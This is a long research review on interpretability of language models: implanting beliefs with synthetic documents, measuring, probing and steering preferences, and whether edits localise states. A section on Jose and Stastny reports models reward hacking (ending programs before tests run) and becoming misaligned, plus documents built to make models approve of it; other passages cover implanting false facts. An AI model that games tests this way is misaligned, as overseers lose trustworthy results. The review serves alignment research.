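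In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that false facts were true, then removed the instruction before testing. The models did not believe the facts. Similarly, Sturgeon, Africa and Black found that training on in-character answers barely changed truth scores. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues also tried adding a notice to each training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. This weakened belief in the most implausible facts but had little effect on the others.

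A model can therefore behave differently in a role than it does by default, and an experimenter can measure the difference. However, these results cover only the default assistant persona.

### Beliefs that pass the tests and still seem shallow

Work from 2026 gives reasons to doubt that the depth tests are sufficient. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of its answers to direct questions but not its behaviour on later tasks. These subjects involve opinions as much as facts, so the result does not directly contradict the success in implanting facts about cakes and Kansas.

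In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns afterwards. They focused on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, such as ending a program before any test can run. Models that learn to do this can become malicious in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable usually prevents the malicious behaviour, presumably because the model no longer associates reward hacking with being bad.

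Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect with a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The implanted belief then passed the behavioural tests of depth. The model approved of reward hacking when asked directly and in related tasks, and continued to do so under adversarial prompts and in debate.

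They next trained the model on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. On a scale where higher scores mean more misaligned behaviour, the document-trained models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in separate runs, while models that had learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The belief did not protect the models and may have made them more misaligned. By contrast, adding the instruction during training kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

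The training documents did steer later learning when they created a new association instead of overriding an old one. After training on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to reward hack also expressed those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents can make a model appear to hold a belief while having unpredictable effects on what it learns next.

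The experiment is strong evidence that the implanted belief lacked one effect of the prompted statement, but it doesn't prove that the model had no belief. Chalmers's distinction between standing and active attitudes suggests one explanation. A statement in the prompt is active every time the model writes code, whereas a belief in the weights may have no effect unless something activates it. A person can also believe that something is harmless and still feel guilty about doing it.

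### Side effects on other beliefs

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that synthetic documents can also change unrelated beliefs. They trained models on documents designed to instil unusual habits, such as self-promotion, and then asked whether various people, companies and things were real. Qwen3-14B's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter was real rose from 1 per cent to 55 per cent after the training, although the documents had nothing to do with him. The average gap between its ratings of real things and unrelated made-up ones shrank from 87 percentage points to 31.

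Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift. Starting each document with a marker, as Slocum and colleagues also did, roughly halved the ratings of fictional and made-up things but also weakened the intended habits.

They got better results by changing when the training happens. A language model first learns to predict text and then goes through further training that turns it into an assistant. Nutter and colleagues trained the earlier version on the documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added that change to the finished assistant:

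new weights = assistant's weights + change learned by the earlier version

This procedure is called grafting. The grafted model believed in the companies and other things invented for the documents as strongly as before, but it gave Harry Potter only a 25 per cent chance of being real. The gap between real and made-up things was 70 points. Much of the damage therefore came from disturbing the assistant's training rather than from the new beliefs. The remaining drift is still evidence against the idea that this method changes only the beliefs it targets.

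The training also made the models' preferences less definite. Nutter and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and estimated P, the probability of choosing one item over the other. They measured definiteness as the average of |2P − 1|, which is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 1 if every choice is certain. In Qwen3-14B, this average fell from 0.65 to 0.33 with ordinary document training and to 0.45 with grafting. If a model chooses differently after an experimenter implants a belief, the experimenter cannot assume that the belief caused the change, because the training may have weakened the preferences behind the choice.

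## Steering and removing preference representations

Researchers have to measure a model's preferences before they can tell whether an intervention has changed them. A single choice is weak evidence, so they combine thousands of choices into one scale. They then look for a direction in the model's activations that matches the scale, and either steer along that direction or project it out.

### From choices to utilities

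In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, from a list of 500. They presented each pair in both orders, because order can affect the answer, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome. They then converted these frequencies into utilities, numbers that place all the outcomes on one scale.

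The conversion uses a formula named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that each option's utility varies around an average from one occasion to the next, and that the model picks whichever option has the higher utility at the time:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here μ is an option's average utility, σ is how much its utility varies, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Nutter and colleagues used a simpler version with σ = 1 for every option.

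Suppose a model chooses writing a story over solving a maths problem 76 per cent of the time, and the maths problem over writing a phishing email 92 per cent of the time. In the simpler version, these figures correspond to utility gaps of 1 and 2. Only the gaps matter, so we can put the email at 0, the maths problem at 2 and the story at 3. The formula predicts that the model will choose the story over the email 98 per cent of the time, since Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98. An experimenter can check this prediction. If the model usually chose the email over the story, its choices would form a cycle, and no three utilities would fit them.

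Mazeika and colleagues found that preference cycles became rarer in larger models, falling below 1 per cent in the largest. They concluded that these models have coherent value systems.

Later tests were less favourable. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied a stricter rule that any formula of this kind implies. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. They tested seven models with up to about 35 billion parameters, and nearly all the sets of choices broke the rule more than random variation would explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman to the athlete. *Incoherent Values?* (2026)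 varied options by degree and usually found an ordered trend in the models' preferences, but the trend was strictly consistent only 59.5 per cent of the time on average.

Utilities that predict choices may also fail to predict other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities that predicted more than 85 per cent of held-out choices. The experimenters then told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition, and compared the work models produced for outcomes they ranked high and low. The paper reports that the preferences failed to act as incentives. A person who wanted an outcome would normally work harder for it, so a utility scale may describe how a model answers one kind of question without describing anything it pursues.

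### A probe for preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for an internal state behind such choices in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to do. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and requests for harmful help. They calculated a utility for each task from the model's choices.

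They then gave the model single tasks and recorded the residual stream vector x where the user's turn ends. A linear probe predicts the task's utility from this vector:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Training finds the w and b that minimise:

sum over tasks of (utility − w · x − b)² + α × (length of w)²

The second term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training tasks. Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to choose α, and kept the last 1,000 for testing. They call w the preference vector.

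Such a probe might only recognise subjects that the model happens to like. Gilg and colleagues therefore distinguish descriptive representations from evaluative ones. A model could represent an ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. They set three conditions for an evaluative representation:

- it predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts;
- its response to a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes;
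- steering along it changes what the model chooses.

On the first condition, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities of new tasks at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. A probe trained on a text encoder, a separate model that summarises a text's content as a vector, did worse in both tests. The preference probes therefore use more information than the encoder can extract from a task's wording.

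For the second condition, the researchers changed the model's preferences and kept the tasks the same. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a response that fulfilled each request, and read the probe at the end of the response. In Gemma's default assistant persona, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play a cruel character called Damien Kross, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher.

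Gilg and colleagues ran the text encoder on the same conversations to check whether the prompt's words about cruelty were enough to reverse the score. The encoder's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not change sign, so the wording can explain some of the shift but, at least as this encoder represents it, not the reversal. The reversal is also less general than the headline result suggests, because it appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's turn in both models, the evil persona narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless tasks without reversing it.

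Smaller changes to the prompt give better evidence for the second condition, and the probe tracked them in both models. Telling a model that it adored or hated cheese changed the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and these changes correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character either love or dislike a certain subject. They ranked 50 tasks by how much this change raised each task's score. The task on that subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

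### Steering the choice

To test the third condition, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream vector. At layer 23 of Gemma, the model chose the steered task about 1 per cent of the time at −0.06 and about 99 per cent at +0.06. A random direction at the same strengths had no effect. The researchers chose this range after seeing the results, but the effect is far too large for that to explain it.

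Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down could make the model avoid it completely, but steering one up only slightly increased the model's preference for it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise them.

Steering can change the probability of one answer relative to another without a matching change in its overall probability. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a model chose between options labelled "2" and "3" in a task about pain and pleasure. The strength of steering correlated at 0.938 with the probability of "2" relative to "3", but at only 0.198 with the probability of "2" among all possible tokens. Steering therefore seems to have acted on the comparison between the options.

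Qwen did not meet the third condition. At the layer where steering had the largest effect, the probe's correlation with utilities was 0.946, slightly higher than in Gemma, but steering shifted the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering did not increase the effect. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of a layer and may weaken this kind of steering. Even so, the evidence that the preference vector causes choices comes from only one model.

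### Removing the same direction

Gilg and colleagues also projected the preference vector out of Gemma's activations at every token and had the model choose again. For 98 to 99 per cent of task pairs, its most common choice over three runs was the same as before the projection. This held at layer 23, where steering works best, and at layers 25 and 32. When they projected out random directions instead, the most common choice stayed the same for only 75 to 96 per cent of pairs.

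Steering alone would probably have led an experimenter to conclude that the direction controls the model's preferences, and ablation alone would have led them to conclude that it hardly matters. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim that the direction predicts and steers preferences, but not that it is the only one that does or that the model needs it.

Redundancy could explain why removing a direction barely changes a model's choices while steering with it changes them a lot. Suppose that ten directions each add 0.5 to the gap between the logits for two tasks, in favour of the first. The total gap is 5, so the model chooses the first task 99.3 per cent of the time. Removing one direction lowers the gap to 4.5, and the model still chooses the first task 98.9 per cent of the time. But if an experimenter steers against that direction by 20 times its normal contribution, the gap falls by 10 to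 −5, and the model chooses the first task only 0.7 per cent of the time.

There is direct evidence that other directions carry similar information. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from recorded activations and trained a new probe on the rest, it predicted the utilities of similar tasks almost as well. They could repeat this several times with little loss. But performance on topics left out of training collapsed after the first removal. The remaining directions seem to carry information about particular topics, such as how much the model likes maths problems, rather than a general evaluation. That may be enough for the model to choose between familiar kinds of task, in which case removing the preference vector should impair its choices more when the tasks are unusual.

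Gilg and colleagues also mention the possibility that removing any one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter. But removing a single random direction changed up to a quarter of the choices, which is evidence against this explanation.

A related and more plausible explanation is that projection removes only as much as the activation contains along the direction. Projecting out a random direction removes on average 1/5,376 of a vector's squared length, which changes the vector by about 1.4 per cent of its length. Activations might contain even less along the preference vector, because it was trained to predict utilities, not to capture a large share of the activation. Ablation would then remove almost nothing, while steering added 6 per cent of the average activation length.

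Random directions changed many choices when the researchers removed them but had no effect in the steering experiment. These results are compatible because the steering score measures net movement towards or away from the steered task, so changes in opposite directions cancel out, whereas the ablation score counts every change. The ablation also affected every token, while the steering affected only the tokens of the two tasks.

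The remaining explanation is that the direction can drive choices but normally does not. Makelov and colleagues showed how a patch can work through such a dormant pathway. Steering might also push activations to values that later layers rarely receive, and those layers might respond by favouring one task. According to *Why Steering Works* (2026), the log-odds of a preferred answer at first change roughly in proportion to steering strength, but stop doing so as activations leave their normal range. A smooth response to mild steering would therefore be some evidence against a purely artificial effect, but it would not show that the model uses the direction without steering.

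A patching experiment by Gilg and colleagues helps locate the choice in Gemma. They copied the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn from a run with two tasks in one order into a run with the order reversed. Single-layer patches had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect at layer 35. The patch still reversed about 31 per cent of choices when the second run contained two unrelated tasks, compared with about 84 per cent when the tasks were the same. The activation therefore encodes both a position, such as "the second task", and the identity of the task. Since removing the preference vector at layer 32 leaves nearly all choices unchanged, the decision must be represented mostly in other directions by that layer.

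An experimenter could separate the explanations by removing preference-related directions together, in increasingly large sets, from the layers where steering works and from later layers. The control would be to remove other directions that account for the same amount of activation. If only the amount removed matters, both removals should do similar damage. If the model ranks tasks using several redundant directions, removing those directions should bring its choices much closer to chance than the control does.

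The experimenter would then remove all the preference-related directions except the original vector, and swap its values between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. Because these values come from ordinary runs, the swap would stay within the normal range. If the directions were redundant, the swap should now reverse many choices, because no other direction still carries the ranking. If the swap has no effect but much larger pushes do, the vector is probably a dormant control. The experimenter should also record the probability of each choice, since a removal can weaken a preference considerably without changing which option the model usually chooses.

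Removing a single larger component can have clearer effects, though on a different kind of preference. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) zeroed components one at a time and found that some had been increasing the preferred behaviour and others reducing it. In some cases, changing one component reversed the outcome. But the experimenters chose the preferred behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews, so the result shows which components help a model meet a given target, not how the model ranks options of its own.

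### Patience and deadlines

The best layer for reading a preference may not be the best one for changing it. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 weighs early rewards against later ones. A probe that classified answers as favouring the short or the long term was most accurate at layer 26 (99.2 per cent). Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and much less well from layer 23 onwards. At layer 22, it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger steering made the model's writing worse.

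Gemma shows the same pattern: probes read preferences best at layer 32, but steering works only at layers 17 to 26. Information can stay readable after the model has used it, so steering at the layer where probes read best may come too late. After layer 35, patching no longer changed Gemma's choice, although probes could still read its preferences. Later layers may also counteract the steering, an effect called self-repair. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that the effect of steering along a probe's direction at one layer faded within a few layers, but lasted to the output when the steering was applied over a range of layers.

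Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether the preference was stable. They offered the model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt gave no deadline, the model chose the larger sum 96 per cent of the time, and for 92 per cent of prompts it made the same choice when the order of the options was swapped. When the prompt set a deadline of one, two or five years, which only the smaller sum could meet, the model chose the larger sum about half the time. It made the same choice in both orders for only 0 to 6 per cent of these prompts, because it mostly picked whichever option was listed first.

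The deadline result is as much a failure of reasoning as of preference, because even a patient agent would reject money that arrives too late. It matters for ablation studies because a component that changed the model's choices under these deadlines might have more to do with picking the first option than with patience. Not every model has this problem. With these deadlines, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in both orders at least 94 per cent of the time, and almost always chose the sum that could arrive in time.

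Even the measured amount of patience depended on the method. A standard questionnaire compares smaller sums now with larger sums later and fits this formula, where D is the delay in days:

present value = amount ÷ (1 + k × D)

People in an earlier study had a typical k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $72 now. Two other Qwen models had values below 0.005, which makes the same $100 worth at least $87. But when Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum to find where each model would switch, the models' preference for immediate rewards was extreme and inconsistent. Steering "patience" in such a model may change only its answers to one questionnaire.

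### Whether belief and preference come apart

The preference vector also distinguishes true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues trained it only on choices between tasks. They asked Gemma and Qwen to repeat statements that both models could reliably judge. True statements scored higher than false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen.

The models may represent truth and goodness in the same way, or the default assistant may prefer saying true things. Gemma's results favour the second explanation. When the prompt told it to play a compulsive liar, the difference went from +1.9 to −1.84. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, so playing one should reverse the model's evaluation of what to say but not its representation of truth. By contrast, when Sturgeon, Africa and Black trained a different model to answer in character, its truth scores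 barely moved. Together these findings suggest that a persona can change what a model favours while leaving most of its information about the world in place, but nobody has shown both in the same model with the same prompts.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue for a closer connection. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct support or oppose 175 statements about values, such as that abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. The activations' positions along this direction correlated at 0.964 with their positions along a direction from judging whether words were positive or negative, and at 0.995 with their positions along one from judging facts about the order of the alphabet.

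Correlations can be this high even when the directions differ. Suppose the activations for true statements are all at (1, 1) and those for false ones are all at (−1, −1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but positions along one correlate perfectly with positions along the other.

The steering experiments are better evidence. Lu and colleagues reasoned that if a model judged values and facts by separate mechanisms, intervening on one would have little effect on the other. But steering along the value direction changed the model's answers to factual questions, and its reasoning changed to match. For example, the model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order by writing that "i" comes before "h". Steering also changed judgements in seven other models.

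But all these tasks require a verdict, such as support, approval or agreement. The shared direction may represent endorsement at a late stage, after the model has assessed values and facts separately. Lu and colleagues expect it to have little influence on a question such as what 3 + 8 is, which requires no verdict. They also found that in smaller models the direction matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones.

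To show that a belief-like state and a preference-like state are distinct, an experimenter needs two interventions with different effects. An extended version of Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example illustrates them. The choice for a rainy day is still between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple.

| Intervention | Advice | Answer to whether umbrellas keep people dry |
|---|---|---|
| None | Umbrella | Yes |
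| Change the belief about umbrellas | Newspaper | No |
| Replace the aim of staying dry with having a snack | Apple | Yes |

Changing a model's belief about umbrellas should affect every plan that relies on them, whatever the plan's aim, and changing its preference about getting wet should affect every choice that bears on getting wet, with or without umbrellas. If every intervention that made an outcome more attractive to the model also made the model think it more likely, beliefs and preferences would not be separate states, and the model would be prone to something like wishful thinking.

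The investment choices could supply a harder version. Steering a model towards patience should make it more likely to choose a larger sum paid in ten years when there is no deadline. It should not make the model choose that sum when the money has to arrive within two years, because patience does not make an investment pay out sooner. The experiment needs a model that respects deadlines without steering, which rules out Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

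### Whose preferences the probe measures

Gilg and colleagues trained the preference vector on the default assistant's choices, so it could represent only what the assistant would like. To test this, they measured the utilities of six other personas: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an introspective AI called Aura, and the evil Damien Kross. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.146. If the vector represented only the assistant's preferences, it should have predicted the evil persona's utilities about as badly. Instead, its predictions correlated with them at +0.243.

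That correlation is weak, accounting for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. But in all 42 combinations of one persona's probe and another persona's choices, the probe did better than we would expect from the similarity between the two personas' utilities. The personas seem to share part of a scale for ranking tasks but to place the tasks differently on it.

Steering along the assistant's vector changed every persona's choices too. The six personas' average rate of choosing the steered task rose from about 5 per cent at one end of the steering range to 95 per cent at the other. The evil persona chose a harmless task when the researchers applied positive steering to that task's tokens. This is evidence against the explanation that the vector merely makes the model follow the persona prompt more closely, because positive steering would then push the evil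 persona towards harmful tasks wherever they applied it.

The steering result is weaker evidence that the personas normally use the same state. If the vector acts on a stage of processing that every persona shares, it could steer them all even if none of them normally uses it. Repeating the removal of several preference directions under each persona would help settle this.

Gilg and colleagues found that each probe was biased towards the persona that supplied its training data, and that the default assistant's utilities had no special influence on the errors. If a single underlying agent with its own preferences were playing every persona, those preferences might bias probes trained on any persona. The results are therefore evidence against the default assistant being that agent, though an agent with quite different preferences would be harder to detect.

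How much personas share preference representations may also depend on how they arise. When the researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, neither persona's probe worked on the other (the correlation was −0.10 for the assistant's probe on the sadist and 0.05 for the reverse). But in Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe transferred to personas trained into the weights, including one trained to hide malicious advice. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to compress the preferences of several personas into the same directions, while a larger one can keep them separate.

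Even the default assistant may not have a single set of preferences. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model chooses among several internally consistent orderings. If it used the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Such mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ordering. But explaining how some models compared city populations also required several orderings, and there the variation presumably reflects different guesses rather than different values.

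If the proposal is right, utilities calculated from many runs are averages, and a probe trained on them might match none of the orderings behind individual choices. One could test this by giving the model the same pair of tasks many times and reading the probe on each run. If the probe's readings for the two tasks change when the model's choice changes, the probe's vector follows the ordering in use at the time. If the choice changes but the readings stay the same, the vector follows only the average.

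## Whether a successful intervention shows where a state is held

An edit can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and steering can change which task it chooses. Localisation is the further claim that the model holds the belief or preference at the place where the experimenter intervened. One reason to doubt this claim is that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best for editing a fact. Hase and colleagues add that a successful edit does not by itself show that the location is necessary for the behaviour, or that another location would have worked less well.

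### Editing sixteen heads for truthfulness

Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch tested this kind of evidence in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They began with inference-time intervention, a steering method that Kenneth Li and colleagues developed to make a model's answers more truthful. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

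The original method has three steps:

1. Give the model questions with true answers and with false ones, and train a probe on each head's activations to tell the two apart.
2. Keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. At each of these heads, subtract the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones, and add a multiple of the result while the model writes.

Other models graded the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the score was the product of the two averages. A model that refused to answer would therefore score badly, even though it would say nothing false.

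Wang and Veitch then applied the same method to 16 randomly chosen heads, and repeated this 16 times. The heads chosen by probing scored much higher, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). The random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the 16 probed heads have a special connection to truth.

Next, they looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained the edit on pairs of true and false answers, so that it raised the probability of the true one relative to the false one. At each layer, the edit adds this vector to the residual stream:

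edit = (a · o) × W b

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W is the matrix that writes those outputs to the residual stream. The vectors a and b are learned in training. The experimenter can confine the edit to certain heads by setting the entries of b for all other heads to zero. Without this restriction, the edited model was almost perfectly truthful and informative, and Wang and Veitch took this as the best result to be expected.

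Optimised edits at the 16 probed heads did about as well as edits to the whole model. Optimised edits at the same random heads that had done badly before also did as well in many cases. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the edit to the whole model, and none of the five had a very accurate probe. If the same proportion holds throughout the model, there are about 200 heads where a single edit could make it truthful.

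### Why the first comparison misled

The original method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edits. If a head's activations hardly differ between true and false answers, its probe is inaccurate, and the difference between its two average activations is mostly noise. The random heads therefore scored low because their edits were poor, and their scores do not show what better edits at those heads could achieve.

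The probed heads did keep a small advantage on a multiple-choice score, which compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed true and false answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might matter for what the model "knows" even if they have no special role in what it writes. A model can give a true sentence a higher probability than a false one and still write neither if both are improbable. Wang and Veitch leave open the possibility that the heads hold the knowledge, but they don't regard the small advantage as rigorous evidence for it.

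The result for single heads is less local than it sounds, because setting parts of b to zero limits where the edit writes but not what it reads. The strength of an edit at one head can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Edits at the other 19 heads also failed to match the edit to the whole model, so some heads are better places to intervene than others, even if probes don't identify them. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit cannot by itself establish where a state is held.

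### Control and normal function

A defender of localisation could reply that an optimised edit is too powerful to be a fair test. Every head writes to the residual stream, so an optimised edit to almost any head can change the answer.

Suppose the logit for a true answer is 1 lower than the logit for a false one, and one attention head contributes nothing to the difference. An edit through this head that shifts the difference by 3 in favor of the true answer makes its logit 2 higher than the false answer's, so the model answers truthfully. But removing the head from the unedited model would not change the difference. The edit shows that an experimenter can control the answer through this head, although the head normally plays no part in it.

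This is a good objection to using optimised edits to learn what a head normally does, but it doesn't restore the earlier evidence, because an ordinary steering vector may also produce a signal that the head never produces by itself. Wang and Veitch note that any successful edit supports localisation in the trivial sense that an edit there can change the behaviour. The strictest sense requires the location to be unique, or at least necessary, which matters to anyone hoping to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads. There may be useful senses in between, but Wang and Veitch see none that would allow the right location to be no better than a random one.

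To test normal function, an experimenter has to show that later steps use the edited value as they would use an ordinary one. For example, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit (0 or 1) that depends on the order of the moves. Partway through, they changed the model's internal representation of this bit but left the written text unchanged.

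In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 and 91 per cent of the time. With the same kind of edit in random subspaces, it did so about 2 per cent of the time. When the experimenters changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, which would not happen if the edit just pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

Shih and colleagues also studied function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs in the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. They also measured how much the activation at the same place changes naturally when a prompt's examples are correct instead of shuffled. The Qwen vector was 77 times as long as this natural change, and the Llama vector was 26 times as long.

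| Intervention at one layer | Effect in Qwen | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full size | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

Each percentage is a share of the effect of patching, at that layer and every later one, activations from the correct prompt. Steering evidently did not work by recreating the model's normal state at that point. Shih and colleagues intervened only at the prompt's last token, so the model may carry task information at other tokens or work out the task in later layers.

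The size of an intervention also matters in studies of preferences. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices with a vector that was short compared with the average activation. The more informative comparison is with the usual difference, along that direction, between activations for tasks the model likes and tasks it dislikes.

Even an edit of ordinary size can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use, as the dispute over subspace patching showed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such departures from normal activity "pernicious", to distinguish them from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to study them by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways stay inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behave as before, and the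 experimenters know exactly which interventions depend on them.

On a task about gender, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful interventions found by distributed alignment search worked mainly through planted pathways. To detect such cases, the experimenters kept the activity of later units within its range in ordinary runs with the same output, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at identifying successes that used the wrong mechanism. These scores apply to pathways that cause unusual activity in individual units, and the test might miss a more diffuse pathway.

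### Scores that depend on the ablation

Many claims about location concern a circuit, a set of components and connections that is supposed to be enough for some behaviour. To test a circuit, experimenters ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, or how well the model still performs. One common measure is:

faithfulness = logit difference with only the circuit intact ÷ logit difference in the full model

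The best-known circuit is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as the one about Mary, John and the bottle of milk. Its discoverers reported a faithfulness of 87 per cent. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the details of the test and found that the score depended heavily on them. When they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole components, and only at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Scores fell when they ablated at every token position.

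A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average and still match the model poorly on many prompts.

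They argue that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to do. In the sentences about Mary and John, the next word is always a name. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the components that work it out. Mean ablation preserves it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Similarly, a proposed circuit for the Eiffel Tower's location has much less to do if the ablation preserves the information that the answer is a European capital.

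*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes two ablations of the same neurons that lead to opposite conclusions about whether they hold knowledge of capital cities. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to two-option questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. Replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from questions about other countries also changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needs this constant signal to answer well, but there is no evidence that the signal contains information about any particular capital.

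Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much such choices affect claims about location by searching for the circuit behind the two-name task in GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings from published work. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about its size and which layers contributed most. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. In the most common statement, the early layers contributed most, while in the next most common, the late layers did.

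Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the statements still conflicted about the layers 27 per cent of the time. Statements based on random circuits of the same size conflicted more often, so the discovered circuits carry some information. The study covers one small model and one task.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

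Suppose researchers agreed on a single set of tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation would then pass. They used networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One learned the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. At least two algorithms can compute it:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

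(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits inside it that reproduced its answers perfectly, and each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also searched the network for two candidate algorithms that always give the same output but go through different intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. An experimenter who tested only one of the algorithms would have had good reason to think that the network used it.

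Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several functions at once had fewer, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to demonstrate it.

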